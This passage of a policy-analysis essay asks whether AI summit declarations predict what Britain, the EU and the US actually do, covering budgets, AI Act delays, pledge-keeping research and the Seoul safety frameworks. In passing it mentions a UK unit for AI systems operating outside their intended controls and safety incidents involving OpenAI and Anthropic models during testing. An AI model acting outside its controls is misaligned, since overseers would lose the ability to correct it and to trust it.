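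Funding then rose in the October 2026 Budget, which included over £700 million for AI (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an extra £120 million for the institute, which would be a 50% increase if it covers the same four years as the £240 million. A new £40 million unit will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls.

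The log-ratio scale from earlier works for pounds as well as for words. Here the safety money takes the place of safety words, and the rest of each package takes the place of growth words:

| Announcement | Safety | Everything else | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240m | £1,760m | −2.0 |
| Budget, October 2026, with cyber and biological security counted as safety | £479m | about £221m | +0.8 |
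| Budget, October 2026, with only the institute and the new unit counted | £160m | about £540m | −1.2 |

Spending shifted towards safety on either definition, as did the wording of the texts Britain signed in February and November 2026. The shift in spending is 2.8 or 0.8, depending on whether a laboratory for detecting biological threats counts as AI safety, so researchers need a codebook for actions as well as for sentences. Coding is harder still because the Treasury justifies the security spending partly as a way to give "investors and innovators confidence to build here", which someone coding by goal would file under growth.

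The Budget came twelve days before the Paris meeting. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in mid-October the government had also proposed a clause to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But a gap of two or three weeks means little. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The same incidents probably led Britain to increase funding and to sign.

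### The European Union

In the EU, growth wording came more than a year before action. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration of November 2024, after two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness. A year later the European Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which had entered into force in August 2024. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final vote in June 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were delayed 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for high-risk systems inside products were delayed 12 months, from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

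Coding this regulation simply as "weakened" would miss some of its content. Legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and cut a grace period for labelling AI-generated content from six months to three.

The parts of the Act that cover the most capable models kept to their timetable. The Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

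The EU delayed rules that mostly protect people's rights and kept its rules on powerful models. This fits the summit texts better than a simple shift from safety to growth does, because "risk" returned to those texts in November 2026 and "rights" did not. The match is partly a coincidence, since legislators set the August 2026 date in the law they passed in 2024, when the summits were still mainly about safety. Comparisons of laws with texts should therefore date a law by when it was adopted, not when it starts to apply.

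Staffing figures are less flattering. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the EU unit that evaluates models. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security, while a member of the European Parliament, Axel Voss, complained that enforcement at home was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Britain's institute has over 100 technical staff but no legal powers, so Britain ranks ahead of the EU on safety when measured by staff and behind it when measured by legal powers.

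### The United States

American statements and summit positions on AI have mostly followed what the government had already done at home. President Biden signed an executive order two days before the Bletchley summit that required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, three weeks before his government refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement.

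The New Delhi declaration was a poor predictor of what the United States did next. The United States endorsed the declaration, which did not mention risk, in February 2026. Four months later it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and in September it obtained a commitment from six companies on audits and internal controls. Yet by early October Trump had dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk's October newsletter, and his government still opposed international regulation. His words contradicted his government's actions, unless one codes the suspension as national security, which is how the government justified it. Under the codebook sketched earlier, the suspension would then be evidence for the security frame but little evidence about loss of control.

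### How often governments keep written promises

Political scientists have tested whether written promises predict action, mostly with election manifestos. They pick out the statements specific enough to check, then record whether the party fulfilled each one fully, partly or not at all. In the largest comparison, Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues (2017) studied more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that entered government were very likely to keep their pledges, and parties that governed alone kept the most.

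That suggests a text is a better guide to action when a single government writes it and has the power to carry it out. It gives much less reason to expect action on a summit declaration, which resembles an agreement among a coalition of up to 92 partners without a shared parliament. Even a single government with the power to act may not keep its word. Labour governs alone with a large majority but had not kept its pledge of binding AI rules 28 months after the election.

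The share of promises a government keeps in each policy area can be more revealing than the total. Ministers reported in January 2026 that they had met 38 of the Action Plan's 50 commitments, or 76%, within a year. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that they had met only half of those on regulation. All 50 come from the same plan, so the gap can't be due to differences in genre or host. It could still be misleading, because buying computers is quicker than changing rules, and some of the regulatory commitments, such as test schemes for new products, were meant to help growth.

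For international promises, the best-known record is the G7 Research Group's. Its analysts choose about twenty commitments from each summit and check what every member did before the next one. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or working against the promise. The group converts the average into a percentage:

compliance = 50 × (average score + 1)

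If four of the eight members, counting the EU, comply fully and four partly, the average is 0.5 and the result is 75%. This can be misread as members keeping three-quarters of the promise, when half of them complied only partly. If every member complied partly, the result would be 50%. Scores for whole summits are often above 75%, so G7 promises are some guide to what members do. The AI sample is too small to compare compliance on safety with compliance on growth, because a selection of twenty commitments from all subjects can include only a few of the dozens on AI that leaders made at Apulia and Kananaskis. That comparison would take a separate project.

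Governments can also score highly without their promises having much effect on what they do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because they only agree to what they would have done anyway. This is a problem for anyone who wants declarations to change behaviour, but it is almost an advantage for measurement, because a government that promises only what it already intends to do is describing its priorities accurately.

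Nobody keeps a comparable long-running score for the AI summits. After New Delhi, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track progress on the commitments from all the summits. The scoring researchers have finished covers companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments that companies made from 2023 on into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They gave a point only where the company had published evidence by the end of 2024.

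In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the 16 companies averaged 53%, from 83% for OpenAI down to 13% for Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those zeros may be due to secrecy, since companies have reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Others occur because the commitment doesn't suit companies that mostly don't build models. The percentages are therefore a minimum for what companies did, and don't show what they would have done without the commitments.

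### Cheap talk and the Seoul safety frameworks

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, not binding and impossible to verify. In a 1982 model, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages carry information only to the extent that the sender and receiver want similar things. Most summit declarations, including New Delhi's, come close to being cheap talk.

The usual reply is that declarations have effects after the meeting ends, because officials build institutions to carry them out and critics gain a standard to hold signatories to. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) credits the early summits with an international scientific report on AI safety and with the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In Britain, Peter Kyle, then in opposition, responded to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 by calling for binding requirements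 on developers. He did not bring in that law as technology secretary from July 2024, so having a standard to cite was not enough to produce legislation.

The frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are the best-documented test. Twenty companies eventually agreed to set the risk thresholds described earlier and to publish a framework explaining how they would respond if a model reached one. By late 2025, eight had not kept the promise to publish, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six companies without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. It also describes IBM's and Samsung's documents as narrower than a framework, and counting those two as failures gives eight.

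Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) have published frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit. Of the 17 companies that started without one, nine published one afterwards. This is a real change in behaviour, although the commitment may not have caused all of it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and the promises were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. They also found that legislators increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish one. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, grades each signatory against the Seoul text, and its director called on them all to "follow through", according to Journal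 of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

The Seoul promise was therefore more than empty words. Unlike most summit texts, it named an action, a deadline and the companies responsible, so outsiders could check whether it was kept. The 2024 promise also continued to have an effect while the declarations were losing their safety language, and a count of new words in 2025 would miss that effect.

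### How strong the link would have to be

Correlation, r, is the natural way to express how closely changes in wording follow changes in action. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no link. If both kinds of change follow a bell curve around zero, there is a simple formula for how often the wording gets the direction of the action right:

share of correct directions = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.5, which many social scientists would be pleased with, the text gets the direction right 67% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the text adds rather little. The share rises to 75% at a correlation of 0.7 and 80% at 0.8. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, but about 0.8 seems a fair minimum for letting text stand in for priorities, because text that gets the direction wrong more than one time in five is a poor substitute for looking at the budget. Text with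 a weaker correlation would still be useful beside other evidence.

The three cases above can't establish that. Even if they provided six changes, two for each government, with a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation would run from about 0 to 0.98. A researcher who observed a correlation of 0.8 would need roughly 75 independent changes to be confident that the true value was above 0.7. Yearly figures for 25 countries over five years would supply 100 changes, four per country, which leaves some room for missing documents.

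Those changes would not be independent, because one alarming incident can influence every government at once, as the events of summer 2026 seem to have done. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each year's average across governments and testing whether the governments whose wording changed more than others also changed their actions more. This test requires text from individual governments, such as their speeches in the UN General Debate, so joint declarations can't be used.

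Budgets also lag behind speeches, so researchers should compare wording with action in the same year and in the year after. They would need to finalize the dictionary or codebook using the early years and test it on the later ones. Safety wording has to be clearly more strongly linked to safety spending than to spending on computing power, the condition that Campbell and Fiske added.

Spending will probably be the hardest government action to compare with words. The international network of AI safety institutes began with ten members, so most countries' safety budgets would be zero every year, leaving no variation to correlate with what their governments say. Laws are more promising because Digital Policy Alert already tracks them in more than enough countries. Someone would still have to read each law and decide whether it strengthens or weakens control of AI, which can be difficult because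 a single law, such as the EU's 2026 amendment, can do some of both.
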